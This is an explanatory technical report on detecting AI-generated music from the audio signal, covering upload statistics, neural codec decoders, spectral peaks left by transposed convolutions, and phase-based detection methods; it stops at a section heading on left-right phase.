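# Detecting AI-generated music from the audio signal: spectral traces, phase and the race with new generators

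## How AI music is made and what a detector measures

Detecting AI-generated music from the audio signal means using only the sound in a file to decide whether software generated the recording. The task became urgent when commercial services such as Suno and Udio began turning typed descriptions into finished songs with vocals within seconds. Streaming platforms, labels and royalty societies now want to know which of the tracks they receive were made this way, but few tracks come with reliable information about their origin.

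The French streaming service Deezer received 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and 50,000 a day that November, according to Music Business Worldwide's *50,000 AI tracks flood Deezer daily*. In early June 2026, Deezer (2026) put the figure at nearly 75,000, or 44% of deliveries. By October it was nearly 90,000, and on peak days these tracks made up more than half of all deliveries, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

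This music accounts for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and most of those streams are fraudulent. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) puts the fraudulent share of streams on fully AI-generated tracks at up to 85% in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. Streaming fraud usually involves bots or fake accounts that run up plays to collect royalties. The upload counts come from Deezer's own detector, so any generated track it misses is counted as human-made. If false alarms are as rare as the company says, the true number of AI-generated uploads is somewhat higher than the published one.

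Listeners are a poor substitute for detection software. Deezer (2025) commissioned the polling company Ipsos to play three tracks, two of them AI-generated, to 9,000 adults in eight countries, and 97% failed to sort them correctly. Getting two of the three right still counted as failing, according to the news article *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*. Random guessing would get all three right 12.5% of the time, so a 3% pass rate is worse than chance. Many people probably mistook the generated songs for human ones. With only three tracks, the result also depends heavily on which songs Ipsos chose.

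A more careful experiment, *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025), paired songs that Suno users had shared online with human recordings from a collection that predates Suno, and analysed 1,232 answers from 308 listeners. In 43% of answers, listeners said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they could not decide. When they named one song as AI, they were right 53% of the time on random pairs, no better than chance, and 66% of the time on pairs of closely similar songs. About a third of all answers were correct. People who had played an instrument for over ten years did better.

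Few people can check their own libraries for AI-generated music. Deezer (2026) reported in November that 74% of streaming users in its second Ipsos survey believed their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. It also reported that 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October brought at least one such track with them.

### Sound as numbers

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is a sample, and the number of samples per second is the sampling rate. CDs use 44,100 samples per second (44.1 kHz) for each of two channels.

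The sampling rate limits the highest frequency an audio file can hold. A wave needs at least two samples per cycle, one for the rise and one for the fall, so the limit is half the sampling rate. For a CD, that is 22,050 Hz, a little above the roughly 20,000 Hz that a young ear can hear. Unless a filter removes them first, frequencies above the limit show up as lower ones. Sampled at 44.1 kHz, a 30,000 Hz tone yields exactly the same numbers as a 14,100 Hz tone, so nobody can tell the two apart afterwards. Engineers call this aliasing, and it also matters when a generator raises the sampling rate of its own signal.

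Audio does not always reach the highest frequency its sampling rate allows. For *MUSEBENCH*, a benchmark of 361,166 tracks, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) used a generator to remix human songs at 32 kHz, then converted the results to 48 kHz. The converted files can hold frequencies up to 24,000 Hz, but the generator's output stops at 16,000 Hz.

A list of samples shows how the pressure moved but not which pitches are present. The Fourier transform supplies that. It rewrites a block of $N$ samples $x[0], \dots, x[N-1]$ as a sum of waves at evenly spaced frequencies:

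$$X[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\, e^{-2\pi i k n / N}$$

Each $X[k]$ is a complex number describing the component at frequency $k f_s / N$, where $f_s$ is the sampling rate. Its magnitude is the strength of that component, and its angle, the phase, is the component's position in its cycle when the block begins. The spectrum is the amount of energy at each frequency, and it depends only on the magnitudes.

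A single spectrum for a whole song would blend the verse with the chorus, so the short-time Fourier transform (STFT) cuts the signal into short, overlapping windows and transforms each one. This gives a magnitude and a phase for each window and frequency. A window of 2,048 samples at 44.1 kHz lasts 46 milliseconds and separates frequencies about 21.5 Hz apart. A longer window separates closer frequencies, which helps in finding narrow peaks, but it blurs the timing. A spectrogram is a picture of the magnitudes over time.

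Rebuilding the waveform requires both magnitude and phase. Listeners are fairly insensitive to phase in steady sounds, which is why people long treated magnitude as the informative part, but wrong phases smear drum hits and make voices sound hollow and metallic.

### From codes to a waveform

A generator that produced music sample by sample would have to get tens of thousands of numbers per second right and keep a song coherent over millions of them. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, of Deezer's research group, explain in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025) that most current systems avoid this by splitting the work.

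A neural codec is a pair of networks, trained together, that compresses audio and rebuilds it. The encoder turns the waveform into a series of frames at a much lower rate. In codecs such as Encodec and DAC, a quantiser then replaces each frame with the index of the closest entry in a learned table, does the same for the remaining error with a second table, and continues through several tables. These indices are the codes, which the decoder turns back into a waveform. Afchar and colleagues ran Encodec at rates as low as 3 kilobits per second, compared with 1,411 for uncompressed CD audio.

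A second model learns which codes tend to follow which, much as a language model does with words, and generates a new sequence to match a text prompt. The codec's decoder then turns that sequence into sound. In MusicGen, an open generator from Meta, the model produces 50 frames per second with four codes in each, and the decoder expands each frame into 640 samples to produce a 32 kHz waveform.

Some systems do not produce codes one after another. Among the ten generators that Liu and colleagues included, MAGNeT fills in masked codes, while Stable Audio Open gradually turns noise into a compressed representation, a method called diffusion. The first version of Riffusion generated spectrogram images that contained only magnitudes, and a separate algorithm estimated the phases. When Afchar and colleagues rebuilt a pipeline of this kind, its phase errors were plainly audible. Suno and Udio have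 not published the designs of their current models, so the two-part account of them is inferred from published systems. Still, all of these designs end with a component that turns a compact description into a waveform.

### Why look for the decoder

A generator's decoder is a much steadier target for a detector than the way the generator composes, because everything the system produces, from metal to lullabies, passes through the same decoder. Afchar and colleagues compare recognising how a generator composes to learning a musician's style, and that style changes with every prompt. In most generators, the decoder lengthens the signal with transposed convolutions, layers that insert zeros between values and then filter the result. These layers leave small, regularly spaced peaks in the spectrum. According to *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026), the positions of the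 peaks depend only on the network's architecture, not on its training data or learned weights.

There is also a statistical reason to leave the composition out. If a researcher's human recordings are mostly classical and the generated ones are mostly rap and pop, a classifier trained on them can score very well by recognising classical music. File formats create the same problem. Riffusion exported all its songs as 192 kbps MP3s, so a classifier might learn to recognise the export setting instead of signs of generation.

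Afchar and colleagues avoided both problems by passing 25,000 human-made tracks through nine decoder configurations and storing each copy at the bitrate of its original. The two versions of a song share their melody, performance and file format, so they differ almost only in the decoder's traces. A small convolutional network distinguished them with 99.8% accuracy from STFT magnitudes, 99.6% from phases alone and 95.2% from the raw waveform. The magnitude-based network also identified 99.9% of 2,500 snippets cut from 50 MusicGen tracks, although its training data contained no fully generated songs. This is good evidence that traces learned from copies carry over to real generator output, but it doesn't show whether the network can detect unfamiliar decoders, because MusicGen uses Encodec, which was among the nine.

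This approach is limited because it measures how the sound was produced, which is not quite the same as who wrote the music. A human performance passed through a neural codec counts as synthetic in this training scheme. A song that an AI system composed and a band then recorded in a studio carries no decoder traces.

Musical content can also be useful evidence. In *Beyond Artifacts*, Han, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a detector from features of the singing, the audio effects and the structure of the song, arguing that low-level traces tie a detector to the generators it was trained on. On a set of songs from recent generators, it beat the strongest competing detector by 18.5 points of F1, a score defined below. Whether low-level traces or musical content work better therefore has to be tested, and the answer depends mostly on how fast the generators change.

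### What detection is not

Detecting AI-generated music is different from catalogue matching, the method behind song-recognition apps and copyright filters. Catalogue matching reduces a recording to a compact summary and searches for it in a database of known recordings. It can establish that an upload is a copy of a particular release, but it can't distinguish a new AI-generated song from a new human recording, because neither is in the database. The two methods can be confused because engineers call the summary an audio fingerprint, while researchers on AI music use "fingerprint" for the traces a decoder leaves in the audio.

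Metadata is the information stored alongside the sound, such as the title, the artist, the software that exported the file and sometimes a cryptographically signed record of origin. Accurate metadata can show immediately whether a track is AI-generated, but metadata can be wrong, and it is often lost when someone converts the file. A detector, as this report uses the term, analyzes only the audio, so metadata doesn't affect its answer.

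### Counting the errors

A detector usually produces a score, and its operator chooses a threshold above which a track counts as AI-generated. Researchers normally treat AI-generated as the "positive" class, so a false positive is a human-made track that the detector flags. Take an invented test with 1,000 tracks of each kind:

| | Flagged as AI | Passed as human |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated tracks | 900 | 100 |
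| Human-made tracks | 20 | 980 |

The false positive rate is the share of human-made tracks that the detector wrongly flags, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The false negative rate is the share of AI-generated tracks it misses, 10%, and recall is the share it catches, 90%. Precision is the share of flagged tracks that are AI-generated, 900 out of 920, or 97.8%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 93.8%, and it drops sharply if either is poor.

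Precision and F1 depend on the mix of tracks as well as on the detector. If the same detector runs at the same threshold on an older catalogue of 100,000 tracks, of which 1,000 (1%) are AI-generated, it catches 900 of the 1,000 but also flags 1,980 human recordings. Precision falls to 31% and F1 to 46%.

Plain accuracy can overstate a detector's performance when one class dominates the test set. Liu and colleagues tested two commercial detectors on 4,500 AI-generated and 1,990 human tracks, a set on which a program that labeled every track "AI" would be right 69% of the time. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two classes, which would give that program 50%.

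AUC measures a detector's performance without setting a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen AI-generated track scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three AI tracks score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two human tracks score 0.5 and 0.2, the AI track scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, giving an AUC of 0.83. A platform that punishes uploaders needs more than the AUC, because a detector with a high AUC can still miss many AI tracks once the threshold is strict enough that it rarely flags human music.

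Deezer says its tool misses about 2 in 1,000 AI-generated tracks and flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. On a day with 90,000 of each, it would miss about 180 generated tracks and flag fewer than nine human ones. The company does not describe the test behind these rates, and the miss rate in particular depends on which generators the test included.

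## Peaks that upsampling layers leave in the spectrum

Transposed convolutions leave peaks in the spectrum, which are faint tones at the same frequencies whatever the music. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2025) traced these tones to the arithmetic of the layers and predicted their frequencies from a few design parameters.

### How one layer copies the spectrum

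A transposed convolution, also known as deconvolution, lengthens a signal by a factor called its stride, $k$. The layer multiplies a short list of learned weights, the kernel, by each input value, places the resulting copies $k$ samples apart in the output, and adds them where they overlap. Inserting $k-1$ zeros after every input value and then filtering the result with the kernel gives the same output. Afchar and colleagues use this zero-filling method because its effect on the spectrum is easy to derive.

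Write $x[m]$ for the input, sampled at a rate $f_{in}$, and $v[n]$ for the zero-filled signal, sampled at $k f_{in}$. Every $k$-th value of $v$ is a value of $x$ and the rest are zeros, so the spectrum of $v$ at a frequency $f$ is

$$V(f) = \sum_n v[n]\, e^{-2\pi i f n/(k f_{in})} = \sum_m x[m]\, e^{-2\pi i f m/f_{in}} = X(f)$$

The zeros add nothing to the sum, so the two signals have the same spectrum at any frequency. The input could hold frequencies up to $f_{in}/2$, and the longer signal can hold them up to $k f_{in}/2$. The spectrum $X(f)$ repeats every $f_{in}$, because raising $f$ by $f_{in}$ multiplies each term by $e^{-2\pi i m}$, which is 1. The added range therefore contains copies of the old spectrum.

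The copies that matter most for detection are those of the component at 0 Hz, which is the signal's average. This average is close to zero in a sound file but usually not inside a network, because many layers add a constant (a bias) to their output and because activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers, shift the average. The ReLU activation, for example, replaces every negative value with zero, which raises the average of a sine wave of height 1 from 0 to $1/\pi$, or about 0.32 (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis*). A constant offset appears in the spectrum as a sharp spike at 0 Hz, and zero insertion copies it to $f_{in}$, $2f_{in}$ and so on. A stride of 8 gives five spikes, counting the original at 0 Hz.

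The kernel then filters the zero-filled signal, multiplying its spectrum by the kernel's frequency response. A kernel with a few weights has a smooth response, so it can raise or lower whole regions of the spectrum, but it cancels a narrow spike only if its response is exactly zero at that frequency. Cancelling all the copies requires a zero at every multiple of $f_{in}$.

A stride of 2 is enough to show this with small numbers. The constant signal 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which is a constant 0.5 plus an alternation between +0.5 and −0.5. That alternation is a tone at the highest frequency the signal can hold, and it is as strong as the constant. A filter with weights $[a, b]$ turns the sequence into $a, b, a, b$ and so on. The constant part is now $(a+b)/2$ and the alternating part $(a-b)/2$, so the height of the peak relative to the constant is

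$$\frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

With $a=1$ and $b=0.9$, the peak is about 5% as high as the constant, or −26 dB (every 20 dB decrease divides the amplitude by ten). The peak disappears when the weights are equal.

*Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (Liu and Liu, 2026) gives the condition under which an upsampling layer with any stride $k$ and any kernel adds no tone to a constant input. The output at position $r$ in each block of $k$ samples, counting from 0, depends only on every $k$-th weight, starting with weight $r$. If $G_r$ is the sum of those weights, a constant input $\mu$ produces the repeating outputs $\mu G_0, \mu G_1, \dots, \mu G_{k-1}$. The layer therefore adds no tone only if all $k$ sums are equal. For a stride of 8, this gives seven equations. A kernel of 16 weights can easily satisfy them, but training would have to find such weights and keep them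 for every channel that carries an offset.

### Stacked layers

A decoder chains several of these layers, and each copies whatever peaks the earlier ones left. Encodec's strides, as Défossez, Copet and colleagues (2022), in *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression*, describe them, are 2, 4, 5 and 8 in the encoder and the same in reverse in the decoder. Their product is 320, so the 48 kHz version works with 150 frames per second. The number of possible peaks grows at each step:

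| Decoder layer | Stride | Rate in (Hz) | Rate out (Hz) | Highest frequency out (Hz) | Possible peaks, counting 0 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 150 | 1,200 | 600 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 21 |
| 3 | 4 | 6,000 | 24,000 | 12,000 | 81 |
| 4 | 2 | 24,000 | 48,000 | 24,000 | 161 |

The finished audio can have a peak every 150 Hz from 0 to 24,000 Hz. In general, if the product of the strides is $P$, there are $\lfloor P/2 \rfloor + 1$ possible peaks.

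The peaks differ because each layer also copies the offset in its own input to multiples of its own input rate. The first three layers all produce a tone at 6,000 Hz, but only the first can produce one at 10,050 Hz. Afchar and colleagues call the pattern fractal-like, with coarse combs of peaks superimposed on finer ones.

The finest spacing between peaks always equals the codec's frame rate, because the product of the strides has to equal the sampling rate divided by the frame rate. *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) gives this stride rule as a design rule. *High-Fidelity Audio Compression with Improved RVQGAN* (2023) lists strides of 8, 8, 4 and 2 for DAC's decoder. At 44.1 kHz, these put possible peaks about 86 Hz apart, 257 in all. MusicGen runs at 50 frames per second, so it could have peaks every 50 Hz. Two decoders with the same sampling rate and frame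 rate have the same possible peak positions even if their layers use different strides, so only the relative heights of the peaks can distinguish them.

Afchar and colleagues checked the prediction inside the 48 kHz Encodec by feeding it real music and averaging the spectrum after each layer. New peaks appeared at the predicted frequencies, and the earlier ones remained.

In the MUSEBENCH study, Liu and colleagues tested the same codec, Encodec, by passing a single click through it. A click contains all frequencies in equal measure, so its spectrum is flat, but the spectrum of the output had regular ripples. Such ripples are hard to see in real music, so the researchers took the Fourier transform of the spectrum itself, which turns an evenly spaced pattern into a few clean spikes. A clip from JASCO, one of the generators in the benchmark, showed such spikes, while human music gave a diffuse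 spread. The click had passed through Encodec's encoder and quantiser as well as its decoder, so this test alone cannot show that the transposed convolutions caused the ripples.

### Retraining the same decoder

If the network's design alone fixes the peaks' positions, training the same network on different music should not move them. Afchar and colleagues tested this by training DAC four times with the same configuration. Two runs used FMA, a collection of freely licensed music, with different random seeds, and the other two used the MTAT and MTG-Jamendo datasets, one each. The seed determines the random starting weights and the course of training, so the two FMA versions ended up with different weights.

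The researchers then passed test tracks through each version and computed spectral fingerprints. A spectral fingerprint is a track's spectrum averaged over time, minus its smooth baseline. Melodies and chords change pitch, so they blur into the baseline, while a constant tone stands out as a peak. The peaks were at the same frequencies in all four versions, but their heights differed slightly.

This strongly supports the claim about positions, with some limits. MTAT recordings are sampled at 16 kHz, so the comparison with that version covers only frequencies below 8 kHz. A conference reviewer asked whether MTAT and MTG-Jamendo share recordings, which would make the training sets less independent than they look. Such an overlap would not affect the comparison between the two seeds, or between either dataset and FMA. The experiment also covers only one design.

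The slight differences in height matter too. As the toy example shows, the strength of the peaks depends on the weights, which training sets. Afchar and colleagues conclude that better training or data seems unable to solve the problem, but this holds only for where the peaks can appear.

### What the derivation leaves out

The derivation follows an offset through zero insertion and filtering, which are both linear operations. Real decoders also have activation functions after each layer and skip connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. Some have normalisation layers that could shrink the offsets. Afchar and colleagues say they have not shown whether the peaks persist through these operations, and they rely on measurements instead.

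If the decoder's input is constant, ordinary convolutions, skip connections and activation functions that treat every sample alike preserve the interval at which a signal repeats. A transposed convolution multiplies that interval by its stride. After Encodec's four upsampling layers, the output repeats every 320 samples, so at 48 kHz it can contain only multiples of 150 Hz. Activations and skip connections can therefore change the strength of these tones, and may by chance cancel them, but cannot change their frequencies. In real music the codes change from frame to frame, and the repeating pattern is only one component of the output.

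Three of the paper's four reviewers nominated it for an award, and the fourth recommended rejection. The fourth objected to the word "proof" because the argument that a transposed convolution equals zero insertion plus filtering relies on a drawing. That equivalence is standard, so the objection concerns the presentation more than the result. Another reviewer suspected that the paper's explanation (copies of the spectrum) and an older one (uneven overlap between kernels) describe the same phenomenon, one in frequency and the other in time. The formula for $G_r$ supports this, because unequal sums form a repeating pattern in time, which appears as peaks in frequency.

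The same reviewer asked whether the analysis applies to systems that generate a spectrogram and convert it to sound in a separate step, as the first Riffusion did. The derivation concerns networks that lengthen a signal along the time axis until it is a waveform, so it does not cover these systems.

### From checkerboards to buzzing

Engineers knew these peaks as a defect long before anyone used them for detection. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) described the equivalent in images, a fine checkerboard texture that networks often produced, and attributed it to uneven overlap. If the kernel size is not a multiple of the stride, some output pixels receive more contributions than their neighbours. With a stride of 2 and a kernel of three weights, all equal to 1, a constant input gives 2, 1, 2, 1, and by the formula above the peak is a third as high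 as the constant. In an image the unevenness multiplies across rows and columns, so some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others.

Odena and colleagues also showed that the pattern depends on which layers use transposed convolutions. An image generator with transposed convolutions in its last two layers made patterns that repeated every two and every four pixels. The four-pixel pattern disappeared when only the last layer had one, and both patterns disappeared when there were none. The patterns were present before training, when the weights were still random, so the training method could not be their only source.

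In audio, the effect is a tone, which Donahue, McAuley and Puckette (2018) measured in *Adversarial Audio Synthesis* using WaveGAN, an early network that generated short sounds directly as waveforms. They initialised the network at random 1,000 times, sent impulses through it and averaged the responses. Sharp peaks appeared at multiples of 250 Hz, 1 kHz and 4 kHz, the sampling rates of its successive layers. WaveGAN's output often had a pitched noise close to the note B, at 247 Hz or a higher octave. Its kernels had 25 weights and a stride of 4, so one in every four output positions drew on seven weights and the others on six.

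WaveGAN, like many audio decoders since, was trained against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated sounds from real ones. In principle, this training should remove the peaks. Donahue and colleagues suspected that it works less well for sound than for images, because checkerboard patterns are rare in photographs, while a steady tone at 1 kHz could occur in a real recording. When they added a 512-sample filter to the generator's output, the filter learned notches at the frequencies of the peaks. Evidently, suppressing the peaks helped the generator but required a much longer filter than those in its own layers.

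Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used a simpler remedy in *MelGAN*, making each kernel exactly twice as long as its stride. Every output sample then receives the same number of contributions, and they reported that this solved the problem. Their decoder converts a coarse spectrogram to a waveform in four stages, with strides of 8, 8, 2 and 2.

Making the overlap equal solved only the part of the problem that comes from overlap. In *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis*, Pons, Pascual and colleagues (2020) fed white noise to an untrained MelGAN and still found horizontal lines in the spectrogram, which are constant tones. With equal overlap each position gets the same number of weights, but the weights themselves differ, so the sums $G_r$ still differ. They also identified the offsets from biases and ReLUs as a source of strong tones, which each later layer copies again. These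 findings cover most of the mechanism that Afchar and colleagues formalised in 2025. The later paper added the number and positions of the peaks for a whole decoder, the retraining test, and the use of the peaks to recognise AI-generated music.

Training reduces the tones but does not reliably remove them. Pons and colleagues trained large networks that differed only in their upsampling layers, all based on Demucs, a model that separates a song into vocals, drums, bass and the rest. In informal listening, the versions with transposed convolutions could still produce tones after training, especially in silent passages and on kinds of sound absent from the training data. Among codecs, the retrained DAC models also still had small but measurable peaks.

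### Decoder designs that weaken the peaks

An interpolating layer addresses the cause of the peaks by filling the gaps with values derived from neighbouring samples instead of zeros. A normal convolution follows. The nearest-neighbour method repeats each value, which is equivalent to applying the toy filter with equal weights. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between values. Both methods keep a constant input constant, so no copy of the offset appears.

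Linear interpolation is the same as inserting zeros and applying a triangular filter. The filter's response is exactly zero at every multiple of the input rate, so it removes the copies of the offset, which fall at those frequencies. This corrects the suggestion by Afchar and colleagues, based on the same equivalence, that their result carries over to linear interpolation unchanged. Pons and colleagues observed the corresponding drop in level around multiples of the input rate for both linear and nearest-neighbour layers.

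Copies of everything other than the offset survive to some degree. Gu and colleagues measured how much by passing steady synthetic notes, from middle C up to nearly 4 kHz, through different untrained layers and comparing the unwanted copies with the notes' own harmonics:

| Upsampling method | Unwanted copies relative to harmonics, average |
|---|---|
| Transposed convolution, random weights | −21.7 dB |
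| Nearest-neighbour interpolation | −25.9 dB |
| Linear interpolation | −48.1 dB |
| Zero insertion with a long low-pass filter | −53.9 dB |

Nearest-neighbour interpolation is hardly better than a transposed convolution on this test. Its filter is zero only at exact multiples of the input rate, which removes the copies of a constant offset. But the test signals are notes, and the filter barely weakens their copies, which lie between those multiples.

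Interpolation weakens the high frequencies that the layer should keep, which Pons and colleagues call a filtering artefact. In their Demucs experiment, transposed convolutions gave the best separation quality at 5.35 dB, followed by nearest-neighbour interpolation at 5.17 dB and linear interpolation at 4.62 dB. Donahue and colleagues had already found that linear and cubic interpolation worked poorly in WaveGAN. They guessed that a generator needs the copies of the spectrum that upsampling leaves at high frequencies to produce fine detail.

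Another alternative, the subpixel convolution, computes $k$ output channels at the low rate and interleaves them into one longer signal. This avoids overlap, but consecutive samples come from different filters, so a repeating pattern can still appear. *Upsampling layers for music source separation* (2021) groups it with the transposed convolution as a source of tones, and groups interpolation with wavelet-based layers as methods that can produce filtering artefacts.

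Removing the offsets is simpler than replacing the layers. Pons and colleagues removed the biases from the Demucs-like network and the ReLUs from its first layer. Before training, the remaining tones had much less energy than in the original network. After training, the separation score was 5.37, about the same as the original's, so weakening the peaks doesn't necessarily reduce quality, at least in that task.

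Gu and colleagues rebuilt the decoder around the last method in the table. They insert zeros, remove the copies with a long filter, and fill the empty high frequencies with filtered noise, which keeps training stable. They also modified the activation functions, because these also generate false frequencies. In listening tests on singing, their large codec scored 83.8 out of 100 and DAC scored 80.6. On one set of professional voice recordings, DAC was slightly ahead, 88.1 to 86.5. The new codec takes almost four times as long to run. It was designed for better sound, and the paper does not deal with detection, but an improvement of this kind would also remove the peaks that detectors look for.

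Some decoders output an STFT rather than waveform samples. A fixed formula, the inverse STFT, then turns its windows into overlapping stretches of sound and adds them up. Gu and colleagues treat Vocos, one such decoder, as free of the copying problem. In their tests, it scored lower on singing than HiFi-GAN, a widely used waveform decoder of the same size (49.8 against 56.3). They attribute the weakness of such models to the difficulty of predicting phase.

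Decoders with an STFT output can still leave peaks in the spectrum. Liu and Liu examined CosyVoice2, a speech generator whose decoder first lengthens its features to 6,000 frames per second and then applies an inverse STFT that advances four samples per frame, for audio at 24 kHz. The average of the predicted windows repeats every four samples, which produces a tone at 6,000 Hz. The last upsampling layer also leaves a peak at 2,000 Hz, which the frame-by-frame synthesis can reflect to $2 \times 6{,}000 - 2{,}000 = 10{,}000$ Hz. In 200 CosyVoice2 recordings, the averaged spectrum had narrow peaks near both 6 and 10 kHz. The study covers only one speech system, but the repetition comes from the frame step, which music decoders of this type also have.

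### What current music generators use

The designs of open systems are public. MusicGen and MAGNeT use Encodec, as Liu and colleagues note, and both therefore inherit its transposed convolutions. Défossez and colleagues built Encodec with a safeguard that MelGAN introduced, a kernel twice as long as the stride $s$. Each layer finishes $s$ output steps and holds the next $s$ in memory for the following frame. Encodec's peaks remain despite this safeguard and full training.

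For commercial systems, researchers have only the audio to analyse. When Afchar and colleagues trained their peak classifier on one generator at a time, it learned clear, regular combs of frequencies from Suno, as it did from DAC and Encodec. Other generators, including Udio, produced fuzzier patterns, but the classifier still recognised them. When trained on one version of Udio, it missed most tracks from another, and the researchers suspect that the company changed the architecture between versions. Liu and colleagues also found that peaks learned from other generators were little help in detecting music from Lyria RealTime, Stable Audio Open and Riffusion. The decoders in these systems either put peaks at different frequencies or leave peaks too weak to use.

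Suno's newer v5 still leaves these peaks. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* used 5,000 v5 tracks to learn a reference pattern between 5 and 16 kHz. The pattern has distinct peaks near 8 and 11.2 kHz, which shift together when someone changes a track's speed. A stack of transposed convolutions would produce a regular pattern like this, but subpixel layers and STFT outputs can also leave regular peaks, so the pattern does not prove that Suno uses transposed convolutions.

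## Phase: what it can and cannot show

Upsampling peaks appear in the magnitudes of the STFT, which also records phase. Companies that sell detection tools often name "phase coherence" as a sign of AI music, but the term covers three different things: how a component's phase changes from one STFT window to the next, how the phases of a single note's harmonics align, and how the phases of the left and right channels align. Microphones, mixing and neural decoders affect each differently, and a recording can score high on one and low on another.

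### Phase from one window to the next

A steady tone's phase advances by a predictable amount between windows. If a new window starts every $H$ samples, a tone at frequency $f$ advances by $fH/f_s$ cycles. At 44.1 kHz, with 512 samples between windows, a 440 Hz tone advances 5.108 cycles, so its phase moves on by about 39 degrees each time. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Back to Ear*, calculate two quantities from the phase $\phi$ at window $t$ and frequency $f$:

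$$\mathrm{IF} = \phi_{t+1,f} - \phi_{t,f}, \qquad \mathrm{GD} = -(\phi_{t,f+1} - \phi_{t,f})$$

The instantaneous frequency (IF) describes a component's pitch, and the group delay (GD) describes when in the window its energy arrives. In a sharp drum hit, all frequencies arrive together, so the group delay is the same across the spectrum.

A microphone or a room shifts the phase of a steady tone by a constant amount, so the phase still advances at the same rate. Vibrato, new notes, noisy sounds such as cymbals, and studio tools that stretch time or correct pitch all make the advance irregular. How regular the phase is in human music therefore depends mostly on the instruments and the editing.

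Neural networks also add phase irregularities. Wang and colleagues built a network that compresses and rebuilds music, and they blame unstable phase for the "electrical buzz" that such networks often produce. When they removed the phase terms from the training objective, the rebuilt music was less clear and had an audible noise like an electric current.

A detector cannot identify generated music by looking for STFT windows that contradict each other, because the windows of a finished audio file are always consistent. They overlap, so they contain many of the same samples. With a 2,048-sample window every 512 samples, each new window adds 512 new samples but yields 1,025 magnitudes and almost as many phases, and these values constrain one another. A generator can produce a set of magnitudes and phases that no sound could have, but converting the set to a waveform removes the inconsistency,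 and the STFT of that waveform is consistent. Side effects such as wobbling tones and smeared drum hits remain, but human recordings can contain those too.

### Phase between the harmonics of a note

A held violin or vocal note repeats almost the same waveform in every cycle, so its overtones keep a fixed phase relation to the lowest frequency, the fundamental. Piano and guitar strings are stiff, which makes their overtones slightly sharp, so the phase relation drifts while the note rings. Rooms and equalisers then shift the phase of each frequency by a different amount.

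In *HARP*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether neural codecs preserve the phase relations between harmonics. They passed 500 synthetic tones, each with a fundamental of 50–200 Hz and 20 overtones, through several codecs and scored phase coherence on a scale with a maximum of 1. DAC scored 0.967 when all the harmonics started in step and 0.987 when each had a random phase. A codec that handles four frequency bands in separate networks scored 0.914 and 0.831 respectively. A decoder like DAC's therefore reproduces the relations it receives, even random ones, while splitting the spectrum damages them. The codes in this test came from encoding existing tones, so the result does not show which relations a generator's own codes produce.

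Yang and colleagues had the original tones for comparison. A detector has only the finished track, and for that case researchers have used the bispectrum, which compares the components at two frequencies with the component at their sum:

$$B(f_1, f_2) = Y(f_1)\, Y(f_2)\, Y^*(f_1 + f_2)$$

Here $Y$ is the Fourier transform and the star marks the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the phase. The phase of $B$ is $\phi(f_1) + \phi(f_2) - \phi(f_1+f_2)$. Starting the analysis slightly later changes all three phases, but the changes cancel, so the result depends on the shape of the sound and not its timing. The bicoherence averages $B$ over many segments and divides by the strength of the components. Its magnitude is near 1 if the phase relation is the same in every segment and near 0 if the relation varies at random. With a single segment it is always 1, so averaging is essential.

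*Detecting AI-Synthesized Speech Using Bispectral Analysis* (AlBadawy, Lyu and Farid, 2019) compared 100 recordings of nine people speaking on podcasts with 1,745 synthetic recordings from five systems. The synthetic voices generally had higher bicoherence and stronger phase correlations. A simple classifier using eight summary numbers per recording reached an AUC of 0.99, which held after compression to 64 kbps but fell to 0.88 with strong added noise.

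One explanation for the difference, from *Exposing AI-Synthesized Human Voices Using Neural Vocoder Artifacts* (2023), is that a real voice bounces around a room, which makes its local phases random. However, a fixed room shifts each frequency by a constant, and that alone would not lower the bicoherence. Late echoes could, because AlBadawy and colleagues used segments of only 64 samples, or 4 milliseconds at a 16 kHz sampling rate, and an echo of sound from outside the segment acts like unrelated sound. If so, a person recorded in a studio with very little echo might look more synthetic.

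AlBadawy and colleagues suspected that synthetic speech had higher bicoherence than human speech because the networks make each new sample depend on a long stretch of past audio. When they disabled some of the filter weights in WaveNet, a speech generator from Google, the magnitude of the bicoherence fell towards human levels, but its phase barely changed. They called this evidence preliminary.

The method does much worse on music. For the MUSEBENCH tests, Liu and colleagues adapted a later speech detector from *Detection of AI-Synthesized Speech Using Cepstral & Bispectral Statistics* (2020). Eight of its 14 features are bispectral, and the other six describe the general shape of the spectrum. On ten-second clips it reached 68.9% balanced accuracy. It wrongly flagged 27.4% of human tracks and missed 39.1% of Suno's and 40.7% of Udio's. It also flagged 44.1% of human music from a collection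 that was not in its training data. Networks that used magnitude spectrograms scored at least 99.5% on the ten-second test.

With 30-second clips, the bispectral detector's balanced accuracy rose to 76.9%. Its miss rate fell to 13.5% on Udio but rose to 71.5% on Suno. Changes this large suggest that the features do not capture a stable property of either generator. The Suno tracks came from versions 2 to 3.5, so the test does not cover newer versions.

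### Phase between left and right

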